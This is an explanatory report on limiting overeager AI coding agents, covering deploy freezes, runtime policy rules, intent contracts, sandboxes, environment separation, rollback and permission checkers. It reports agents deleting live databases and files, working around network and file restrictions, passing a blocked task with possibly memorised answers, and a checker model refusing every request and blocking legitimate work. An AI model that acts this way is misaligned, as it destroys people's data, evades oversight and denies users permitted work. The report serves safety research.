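A pipeline check no longer depends on the agent's memory, but someone has to add it to the pipeline. GitLab's *Set a deploy freeze in the UI* describes an original design in which a deployment freeze had no effect on a pipeline until the team edited its pipeline file. The edit is a single condition, `$CI_DEPLOY_FREEZE == null`, which lets the release job run only when no freeze is in force. In a feedback thread, GitLab's *Docs*, a user reported that the documented example seemed wrong.

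The pipeline check can also have a bypass. GitLab's *Production Change Lock* describes an internal check that halts deployments during a freeze unless someone sets the variable `CHANGE_LOCK_OVERRIDE`. Service owners can set it themselves, but an exemption from a hard freeze requires approval from a senior director or a delegate. An agent with an owner's access could presumably set the variable without that approval, which would reopen the gap between technical permission and authorisation that the check was supposed to close.

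A time condition can build the freeze into the permission itself by allowing changes to live invoicing only before 6 p.m. on Thursday or from 9 a.m. on Monday. The service applies the condition to each request, whether it comes from the pipeline, a script or a command typed by hand. The team must restrict every credential that reaches the service, including any database password, which typically works at all hours. It must also plan for emergencies, when an administrator could approve an exception by issuing a credential for one repair. If the team extends the freeze to Tuesday and nobody updates the condition, the agent can make changes again on Monday morning.

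### A policy rule written out

Runtime policy systems check each tool call against written rules just before it runs. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give the example of a rule that asks the user to confirm a bank transfer unless the recipient is a family member. A rule for Alex's clean-up could take the same form:

```
rule @check_artifact_owner
trigger DeleteArtifact
check !owned_by_requester
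enforce user_inspection
end
```

The `trigger` line makes the system evaluate the rule whenever the agent is about to delete an artifact. The `check` line is true if the artifact does not belong to the person who made the request (the exclamation mark means "not"). In that case, the `enforce` line pauses the agent and asks the user. The rule could instead stop the agent, run a different action or have a language model re-examine the plan. The rule is easy to read partly because the difficult logic is in `owned_by_requester`, a small function that looks up the owner and that a programmer still has to write.

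*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments. It checks forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows, so a forgotten rule tends to stop legitimate work instead of letting the agent exceed its limits. The rules can test only what is in the call. If Alex owns seven artifacts, and a deletion call contains an artifact's ID but not its owner, the policy has to list all seven IDs.

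An organisation can also set fixed *Progent* policies that apply to every task, and a policy for one task can't allow a call that the fixed policies forbid. These policies suit a freeze, but the rule language has no condition for the time of day, so someone would need to add the rule on Thursday and remove it on Monday.

### Who writes the rules

Every such system needs somebody to write correct rules and keep them correct. *Progent* includes tools that catch type errors and overlapping conditions, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing Progent's policies by hand as error-prone. Rashidi found that all the enforcement mechanisms in a survey of 39 papers assume an honest policy author, and that none deals with mistakes in the policy.

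Permissions also accumulate when users grant them for convenience. When a Claude Code user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, the harness saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository.

Writing a policy for every task would avoid this but take a lot of work. If 50 people each give agents 20 tasks a day, and each policy takes two minutes to write, the organisation spends about 33 hours a day writing them. Kanchi claims that permissions limited to a single task are unachievable at scale, which is plausible if people have to write the policies.

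*Progent* uses a language model to draft a permission policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether each proposed policy allows only tool calls that the current policy already allows. If so, the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval, which may come from a person or an automatic setting. A mistaken update therefore can't widen the agent's permissions without that approval.

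Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in emails, web pages and other data that the agent reads. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 2.5% with a policy drafted from the request alone. With policy updates, the rate was 1.0% even when the system approved every expansion, and zero when a person reviewed them. The agents still completed about as many of their ordinary tasks. 6% of updates needed approval. At that rate, an organisation with 1,000 tasks a day and five updates per task would have about 300 approvals a day.

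Generated rules were less complete in the *AgentSpec* tests. When OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for simulated robot tasks, 95.56% of what the rules flagged was hazardous (precision), but they caught only 70.96% of the hazards (recall). In driving tests, generated rules prevented law-breaking in five of eight scenarios, while hand-written rules did so in all eight. These results are from 2025 and used older models, so current models would probably write better rules.

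The main difficulty with well-meaning requests is that the policy writer reads the same request as the agent, and a better model would not change that. If Alex asks to delete the stale artifacts for some tickets and doesn't mention ownership, a generated policy may well allow the agent to delete everyone's. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous task can produce an overly broad policy. Their remaining failures on a second benchmark mostly involved attack tools that looked closely related to the user's task. Overeager actions nearly always look related to the task, so *Progent*'s success against attackers probably overstates how well generated policies would contain overeager actions.

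### Intent Contracts

Another way to narrow what an agent can do is to take away its tools. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Contracts*, split the agent into a strong model that plans and a smaller, trusted model that acts. "Trusted" means that they assume the small model is trying to follow the user, not that it is always right. Each step works as follows:

1. The planner submits a contract with a goal of at most 100 words, an exact quotation from the user, the network addresses and file locations the step may use, and a policy for errors. The goal can't contain commands.
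2. Ordinary code checks that the user really wrote the quoted words and that the contract doesn't exceed the configured limits.
3. The trusted model compares the goal with the user's messages, decides which part the user authorised, and writes at most one tool call for it.
4. The planner receives the output and writes the next contract. The trusted model sees only a receipt showing the size of the output and whether the command succeeded.

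The researchers tested this on three of the four task families in Ji, Li and colleagues' benchmark of vaguely scoped requests. They compared it with the planner working alone and with two arrangements in which the small model reviewed the planner's commands. Many runs stalled on an unfamiliar name for the environment, so the researchers repeated the 96 prompts with that name explained:

| Arrangement | Safe completions | Runs with an unauthorised action | Median time per run |
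|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone, with tools | 21 | 14 | 25 seconds |
| Reviewer sees the command | 32 | 25 | 74 seconds |
| Reviewer also sees the stated intent | 19 | 18 | 105 seconds |
| Intent contracts | 35 | 29 | 210 seconds |

Contracts produced the most safe completions, but also about twice as many runs with unauthorised actions as the planner alone. They mostly made the system act more often. Among runs that changed anything, 45% included an unauthorised change with contracts, compared with 40% with the planner alone.

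Unauthorised actions occurred only when a request covered a range of tickets and the planner had to work out which objects the user meant, never when the request named an exact object. The trusted model can confirm that Alex wrote "my stale jobs", but it can't see the environment, so it can't check whether the jobs in the contract are Alex's. The researchers tried telling it to decline if it was unsure, but a contract listing specific jobs beside a genuine quotation gave it no reason to decline. Unauthorised actions occurred in 30 runs, compared with 29 without that instruction.

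In these tests, the contracts listed all 181 objects that the system changed, so a reference monitor could have supplied the missing fact by looking up each object's owner before the call ran. Wang, Zhu and colleagues did not test contracts with such a monitor. The complete record is still useful, because an auditor can compare the listed objects with the user's request without interpreting a script.

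Contracts have a clearer advantage when a plan mixes authorised and unauthorised work. The researchers secretly added an extra request to the planner's copy of the user's message. The contract system finished the real task in 27 of 30 runs, while the reviewer that saw the stated intent finished it in 16. Neither system carried out the extra request. A reviewer can only accept or refuse a whole command, whereas the trusted model can carry out the authorised part.

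A related design, *EPISTEME* (2026), lets the agent keep its shell but requires it to declare a type and a reason for every command. The harness runs the command, compares the files before and after, and records any mismatch with the declaration. This could reveal that a command declared as read-only deleted something, but only after the deletion.

### How agents work under tight permissions

Narrow permissions also stop some legitimate work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this cost by running 12 combinations of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of work done through a command line. They used three levels of restriction:

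- The control level gave the agent full administrator rights, an open network and files it could change freely.
- The non-root level removed only the administrator rights.
- The strictest level also limited the network to 205 approved addresses, made most of the file system read-only and locked down privileges further.

Each combination attempted every task three times at each level, for 9,612 runs in total. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they found out through ordinary system errors. Every combination succeeded less often and cost more at the strictest level, but by very different amounts:

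| Model | Success, control | Success, strictest | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 65.2% | +35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | +21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | +16% |

Part of the loss was unavoidable because the strictest policy made seven tasks impossible. Some required the agent to install a program in a folder that the policy had made read-only. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% without administrator rights and to 65.1% at the strictest level. Removing administrator rights accounted for about three-quarters of the loss on these tasks.

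An organisation can predict much of this drop in success before it deploys an agent. The researchers replayed the benchmark's own solutions under the strictest policy. On tasks where those solutions still worked, agents' success rate barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). On tasks where they failed but another solution was possible, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A company could similarly replay scripts from its recent work, then loosen the rules that block jobs it wants agents to do.

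Agents seldom gave up when the system refused an action. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Runs with at least one network refusal had 10.5 on average, and one had 171. Some of these repeats probably came from installation programs that retry automatically. Agents didn't repeat attempts after errors that looked final, such as a refusal to write to a read-only folder.

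Agents often worked around the restrictions. In 200 restricted runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks where the median cost had roughly tripled, nearly all of the increase came from workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data. In 13 runs of a task that needed a blocked dataset, agents submitted the exact expected answer and passed, even though the policy should have prevented them from computing it. They may have remembered the answer from training.

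Rebuilding a tool in its own workspace is a good way for an agent to respond to a refusal, but similar persistence could lead it to search for another credential. Davidovich and colleagues didn't measure how well restrictions protect a system, only their drawbacks, so the results don't show how often agents would do this.

The wording of a refusal may affect what an agent tries next. *Progent*'s default message gives a reason for the block and adds "Please try other tools or arguments". That is reasonable advice if the policy covers every tool the agent can reach. But if the policy's author forgot to restrict the agent's shell, the message could encourage the agent to attempt the blocked action there.

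## Environment separation and recovery

Environment separation keeps development, test and live systems apart so that work in one can't change another. If an agent has no credential for the live database and no network route to it, it can't change the live records, even if it can't tell a test database from a live one. This takes less foresight than a policy rule, because people writing a rule have to anticipate the action it forbids.

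### Ways to keep an agent away from live systems

Separate cloud accounts give each environment its own credentials, so a command that deletes everything in the test account can't touch the live one. Separate networks add protection if a live password ends up in the wrong environment, because the agent there can't connect to the database that accepts it. Northflank, a hosting company, points out that staging and production still form a single "trust zone" if staging holds a key that can write to production, even if their web addresses differ. Each environment needs its own databases, queues, caches and file stores.

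A sandbox restricts what programs can do on one machine. According to Anthropic, the sandbox in Claude Code lets commands change files only in the current working directory and limits their network access. The operating system enforces both limits on each command and on any script or program it starts. This matters because agents often write a script and run it, and checking the text of the first command doesn't reveal what the script will do. The sandbox covers only shell commands, and Anthropic does not consider it sufficient by itself for fully unattended work, so it suggests adding a container or virtual machine that encloses the whole agent.

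A database branch gives the agent realistic data to work on. Neon, a database company, uses copy-on-write, in which a new branch shares the original's stored data and the system saves only later changes. Creating a branch is therefore fast even for a large database, and the agent's changes stay in its own branch.

A plan-only mode also keeps the agent from changing anything, but only if the harness enforces it, which Cursor's did not always do.

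To get a finished change into the live system, the agent can hand it to a release pipeline that has its own credential and checks. In July 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) announced a planned service of this kind from Prisma, which makes database tools. An agent would request a migration without holding any credential that can modify the live database. The service could first try the migration on a copy, and would take a backup immediately before running it on the live database.

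If a pipeline automatically releases whatever an agent sends, the agent's working environment is not separated from the live one. In *Auto deleted files*, a post on Cursor's support forum, FinDevAI reported that an agent had deleted 900 of the 1,024 files in a repository and passed the deletions on to the live server through GitHub. The user didn't supply a log, so the cause is unclear, but the route is plausible because many teams release automatically from GitHub.

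### What Replit changed

Replit introduced separate development and live databases after the July 2025 deletion, according to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, a third-party summary of the company's announcement. The feature was in beta for new apps, and Replit planned to extend it to all users. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) also lists a checkpoint and rollback system, better use of documentation by the agent, and plans for a chat-only mode.

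According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database but can read live data through a read-only replica. In the agent's sessions, the standard database address points to the development database, so the script the agent ran in July 2025 would now normally change only development data.

Changes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit gave that job to a conventional program that compares the two structures. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* describes this approach as deterministic. The publishing screen flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy of the live database, and waits for approval. The agent could not cause a loss of live data alone, but it can still contribute to one. If it has renamed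 a column and the user does not confirm the rename, the live data in that column is lost.

The separation also had a gap for almost eleven months after the incident. Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database address, so both apps and their published versions used one database. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026. It also tells users to check whether their app uses another company's database, which the agent could presumably change if the stored credential allowed it.

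Soon after the change, SaaStr wrote that Replit had addressed many of its problems, but still doubted that people without a developer should build commercial apps this way. Its assessment came too early to show how well the change worked. Replit's documentation describes the design. A better test would be to compare the share of apps whose live databases the agent damaged before and after the change.

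### Where separation leaks

Planned separation between environments often fails because of one line in a configuration file. Madden describes an agent that was asked to change one field in a database schema and dropped 87 tables. The project's `.env` file, where developers keep addresses and passwords, pointed at the live database, and the tool did not check which database it was changing.

In older versions of Prisma, an agent could erase live data just by planning a migration. To plan one, Prisma replayed the project's past migrations in a disposable "shadow" database, which it wiped at the start of every run without asking. Some hosting companies require the user to supply that database. If the user entered the live database's address, Prisma wiped the live data. Madden links this setting to a case in late July 2026, when a developer found every live table empty ten minutes into an agent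 session.

Prisma 8 marks each database with the version of the schema it satisfies, and a migration runs only if the database is at the right starting version. Madden, whose company sells Prisma, says this stops a migration when the `.env` file is wrong. It should if the test and live databases are at different versions, but if they are at the same version, as they may well be just after a release, the check would pass on either one. Madden also concedes that no tool can stop an agent with the live credentials from connecting directly.

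Environments can also share a control plane, the interface customers use to create and delete servers, databases and storage. The deletion at PocketOS went through the hosting company's control plane, so a firewall around the live database would not have prevented it.

### A test copy that led back to the live files

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The account comes from a post that Reddit no longer shows, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SecurityLab's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

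InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes an agent working on a project that analysed historical data on stock options. The developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its corrections on the copies, and leave the original environment alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror.

The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote a second script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. These led to the live project. The new script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted files in the live project. It logged 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were in the old mirror.

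The agent was mistaken about where the boundary lay. It had been told to leave the live files alone, and deleting the old mirror was a reasonable step in the task, but some paths that began inside the mirror ended outside it. A more emphatic instruction would probably not have helped, because an agent that mistakes a junction for an ordinary folder will think it is already complying. The agent also had no obvious reason to ask. This differs from the Replit deletion, where the freeze covered the live database whatever the agent believed about its contents.

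The script could have resolved each path to its real location and stayed inside the mirror. Even counting the files before deleting them would have shown more than seven times as many as the mirror held. The developer could also have run the agent under an account that could read the live files but not change them, a safeguard that wouldn't depend on the quality of the agent's script.

On Windows, the developer could have used Claude Code's built-in sandbox only inside WSL2, a Linux system within Windows. On a supported system, the sandbox blocks changes outside the working directory, but it would have allowed the deletions if the mirror and the live project were both inside that directory.

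Agents can mistake one location for another even when no hidden links are involved. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

### Backups and delayed deletion

The junction deletion was hard to reverse because the project's history was stored alongside its files, in a folder called `.git`, and the script reached that folder too. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but it no longer had the files' contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository.

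A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. Madden mentions an agent that deleted a cloud database along with its snapshots, and the same thing happened at DataTalks.Club. According to a secondary account by GUVI, Replit now saves the code at every agent checkpoint to a remote copy that can't be altered, so a project should survive even if the agent deletes its entire file system.

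Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. When a user removes a live database, Replit disables access immediately but keeps the data for seven days so its support staff can restore it. This covers only removal of the whole database; deleted rows or tables need a different kind of recovery, which depends on how much history the system keeps. The delay also has to apply to every way of deleting something, which was not the case at Railway when PocketOS lost its volume.

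Teams also need to test their backups by restoring from them. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet cited unnamed sources who said an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error with no AI involved. The incident shows what a team can lose when a backup fails, though it is not a case of an agent overstepping.

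The production company's backup didn't work, but the raw footage survived, so the team could edit the season again. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites Aftonbladet's estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) reports that the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027. A software team that kept its source data but lost months of cleaning and labelling would be in a similar position.

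### Actions that can be rolled back

Databases have long grouped changes into transactions, which take effect either completely or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole task. The transaction commits, making its changes final, only if the result meets the task's conditions and breaks none of a set of rules. Otherwise, the system rolls back the changes or compensates for them with an offsetting action, such as refunding a payment.

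Systems differ in when they prepare to undo an agent's actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes two earlier designs. SagaLLM has a language model write a compensating action for each step before the work begins, then runs the compensating actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of what the agent has done, and a separate undo agent reverses those actions, starting with the most recent. SagaLLM's compensating actions could be wrong, because a model writes them.

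Another approach is to hold back irreversible effects. *Cordon* (2026) delays them until it can check the whole task, including the agent's authority. *Atomix* (2026) compensates for reversible actions if the task fails, and doesn't release irreversible ones until the transaction commits. In its tests, it released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. Atomix mainly addresses conflicts between agents or plans that run in parallel, so these results don't show that it could recognise a message the user never authorised.

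A transaction protects a boundary only if its commit conditions include that boundary. Suppose the condition for Alex's clean-up is that no stale artifacts remain for the given tickets. Deleting all ten artifacts meets that condition, so the system commits the deletion and the colleague's three are permanently lost. The system would catch the mistake only if the conditions also included a rule about ownership.

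Snapshots avoid this problem because someone can restore them after the task appears to have succeeded. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the state of a resource before any action the system classifies as destructive. But the system has to identify which resource the action will affect. In the junction case, a snapshot of the mirror alone would not have contained the live files.

Few research systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and some of those restore only the agent's own memory. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), software can always remove something from an agent's context, but whether it can reverse a change to the outside world depends on the action.

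| Action | What recovery can do | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database | Restore the last working backup | Records made since then, and the time lost |
| Sending a message | Send a correction | The recipient's not having read it |
| Disclosing personal data | Ask recipients to delete it | Control over copies they have made |
| Exposing a password | Replace the password | Anything someone did with it in the meantime |
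| Making a payment | Request a refund | Money the recipient refuses to return |

### What separation can't express

All ten artifacts, Alex's and the colleague's, are in the development store. Separating it from the live system would protect the live system from Alex's agent, but it would not protect the colleague's artifacts. A test environment can also contain valuable work that exists nowhere else. Mergify, which makes tools for software teams, published an account of an agent that deleted 29 git worktrees, which are separate working folders for one repository. The user had accepted the agent's offer to remove the ones no longer needed. The branches survived, but uncommitted changes were lost. Giving each task its own environment would make ownership clearer, but people often need to share results.

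Separating environments doesn't limit the purposes for which an agent uses what it can reach. Replit's read-only replica prevents the agent from damaging live data, but the agent can still read customer records that a task doesn't need. Unnecessary reading was the most common kind of drift in the benchmark by Cao and colleagues, and restoring a backup can't undo a disclosure. A test copy that contains real customer data carries the same risk.

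Some tasks also have to change live systems. An agent can rehearse a database migration on a copy, but the copy won't reproduce every condition of the live service. An agent that cancels a customer's order or restarts a failing service has to act on the live system, often within minutes. For that work, the team has to give the agent access and protect the system with a narrow credential, the agent's own judgement, or a check on each action before it runs.

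## Approval by people and by automatic checkers

The simplest check on a live action is to ask a person to approve it before it runs. A person can apply limits that aren't encoded in any credential, such as a colleague's request to keep certain results. But this works only if the person knows about the limit, understands the command, and is still paying attention after dozens of prompts.

### Approval fatigue

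Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. According to the announcement, users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented. But many had arranged to avoid the prompts about single actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these prompts, and nearly half of active command-line users had saved a rule that allows any shell command or any script in a language such as Python.

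Even an attentive user may be unable to judge an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

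Repeated approval is also poor evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes some repeated approval to fatigue and delivery pressure, and argues that a harness shouldn't treat it as consent to similar actions later. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach, and they couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

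Human reviewers might catch more harmful actions if agents asked for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request, and finds that sending that reviewer more actions can make the outcome less safe. This finding comes from a calculation, not a study of real reviewers. Microsoft has argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

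Users can also write rules in advance, but this gave less protection in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, one relied on automatic review, and one first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The reported counts imply that the rule-writers blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% for the group that approved each action and 54% for the group that relied on automatic review. The rule-writers chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the actions they were asked about.

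### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a permission checker. Soldani notes that since version 2.1.283 interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic describes a process with several steps:

1. The harness applies the user's own permission rules and allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search. It sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
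2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the checker, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes outside the project.
4. In the first stage, the checker gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
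5. If it flags the action, a second stage examines the same input and reasons before deciding.
6. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block.
7. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness returns control to the user. If the session has no user to ask, the harness ends it.

The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the checker to a bad decision, and the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. Anthropic tried including both and found that the checker did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the checker blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

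The checker has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people. The last group includes changing a job that the agent didn't create. Under its instructions, the checker must also treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion.

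### Anthropic's own measurements

Two rates describe a checker's errors on the actions it judges. The miss rate is the share of out-of-scope actions that it approves, and the false-block rate is the share of authorised actions that it blocks. A checker that approved everything would have a miss rate of 100% and a false-block rate of zero.

In Anthropic's first evaluation of auto mode, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from Anthropic staff's sessions and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls, so adding the second stage means far fewer ordinary calls are blocked but more overeager actions are missed. Because the test included only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate for both stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

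In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had approved the action. For example, one user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) didn't mention force-pushing, a way of overwriting a branch's history. The checker found something that looked like approval and didn't check whether it covered the action's full effects. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had already warned that the checker may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or it lacks context about the environment.

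In August 2026, Anthropic compared the checker with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

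Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and the testers caught only six of those. For commands of this kind, adding a habitual approver to the checker would have stopped very few more. But the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers working on their own live databases would probably read more carefully. Yan's participants blocked a much larger share, perhaps because they had only 18 actions to judge and no coding to do.

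Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, a model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

### Auto mode on vague requests

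Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on AmPermBench, the benchmark that includes Alex's artifact clean-up. Its 128 prompts ask the agent to delete branches or artifacts, cancel jobs or restart services, and they vary in how clearly they identify the target. A fixed answer key lists the objects that the agent may change. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes:

- Auto mode approved 115 of the 142 out-of-scope changes, a miss rate of 81.0%.
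- It blocked 22 of the 111 authorised ones, a false-block rate of 19.8%.

Part of the problem was that 93 of the changes were file edits inside the project, which never reached the checker. On the 160 changes it judged, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false-block rate was 31.9%. Most of the missed artifact deletions were edits to `objects.json`, which recorded the simulated store's contents. The agent edited such files when it couldn't find the expected command.

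That route exists partly because of the simulation, since editing a local list wouldn't normally delete anything from a real cloud store. But some teams keep live settings in project files that a pipeline applies automatically, and for them an unchecked edit could matter a lot.

The overall benefit was small. The agent completed 29.7% of tasks safely with no permission checks and 32.8% in auto mode.

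### Three checkers on the same requests

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 prompts with newer models in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They labelled each action with a program that applied the answer key, whereas Ji and colleagues had used a language model.

| Harness | Out-of-scope actions approved | Miss rate | Authorised actions blocked | False-block rate |
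|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 | 54% | 19 of 52 | 37% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 | 93% | 12 of 116 | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 | 80% | 15 of 49 | 31% |

None of the checkers reliably distinguished out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other two blocked authorised actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones.

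These rates can't be used to rank the checkers, because each checker judged its own agent's actions and the agents proposed very different ones. Claude Code's agent, for example, proposed far fewer out-of-scope actions than Codex's. Out-of-scope changes remained at the end of 13 of the 128 tasks in Claude Code, 54 in Codex and 24 in Qwen Code.

The checkers had little information to judge by, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke only unstated rules. The answer key excludes an artifact if it is in the wrong environment, has the wrong owner or belongs to the wrong software component. A careful person who read the request and the earlier tool results couldn't have known that only artifacts from the `auth` component were in scope.

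A checker could still refuse to approve any target that the user hadn't named, as Anthropic's instructions seem to require. But it would then block Alex's own seven artifacts along with the colleague's three. When the text doesn't distinguish the two groups, a more lenient checker makes the opposite error and approves the colleague's three as well.

Yang and colleagues found that the answer key mostly depends on rules that the prompts don't contain, although Ji and colleagues present it as a mechanical application of limits in the prompt. Some prompts do include such limits, such as "my stale job". The benchmark also calls the development queue "the workbench lane", which a checker would have no obvious way to interpret. The 81% miss rate therefore partly measures how often auto mode failed to guess an unstated rule.

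### Stronger models and more information

If the rule is missing, a better model shouldn't help much. When Yang and colleagues sent the recorded actions to a stronger model from each company, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code.

Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24 with the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as its checker, but the drop didn't reflect better judgement. The model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict. The refusals also blocked legitimate work, which the miss count doesn't capture. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

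Failed reviews can look like good judgement in other tests too. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested a small Qwen model that had to give its decision in a structured format. The model stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of them only because the harness couldn't parse its answer, and it let through only 10 of 80 lawful ones. When the researchers forced valid formatting, it still stopped all the forbidden operations and let through 71 lawful ones.

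Adding a second checker can also block lawful requests. A larger Qwen model wrongly approved one of 1,215 access requests. Adding a second model after it prevented that error but blocked 171 lawful requests.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving checkers more information about the targets. Across ten configurations of nine models, the average miss rate was 58% with the usual input, 62% when the checker could read tool results, and 59% when it could also read each target's owner and status. They cite another benchmark, *AuthGateBench* (Zhuang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), among studies that test standalone models as authorisation gates and give them such facts, though these facts can't replace a missing rule.

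### What changed when the scope was stated

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request. For the artifact clean-up, it allowed the agent to delete only artifacts in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to the `auth` component. The checkers judged the same recorded actions again:

| Harness | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
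|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas changing the model had mostly reduced one kind and increased the other. The starting figures differ from the earlier ones because the checkers' results vary between runs. Claude Code's usual checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three runs, so a difference of a few misses means little.

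The agents improved even more than the checkers. Each harness ran all 128 tasks again with the scope stated, and in these 384 runs no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in exactly the right state rose from 25% to 94% in Claude Code and from 34% to 99% in Codex. In Qwen Code it rose only from 21% to 49%, partly because the agent kept trying to write to a memory file and left tasks unfinished. The reruns can't show how well the checkers work, because there were no out-of-scope actions to catch.

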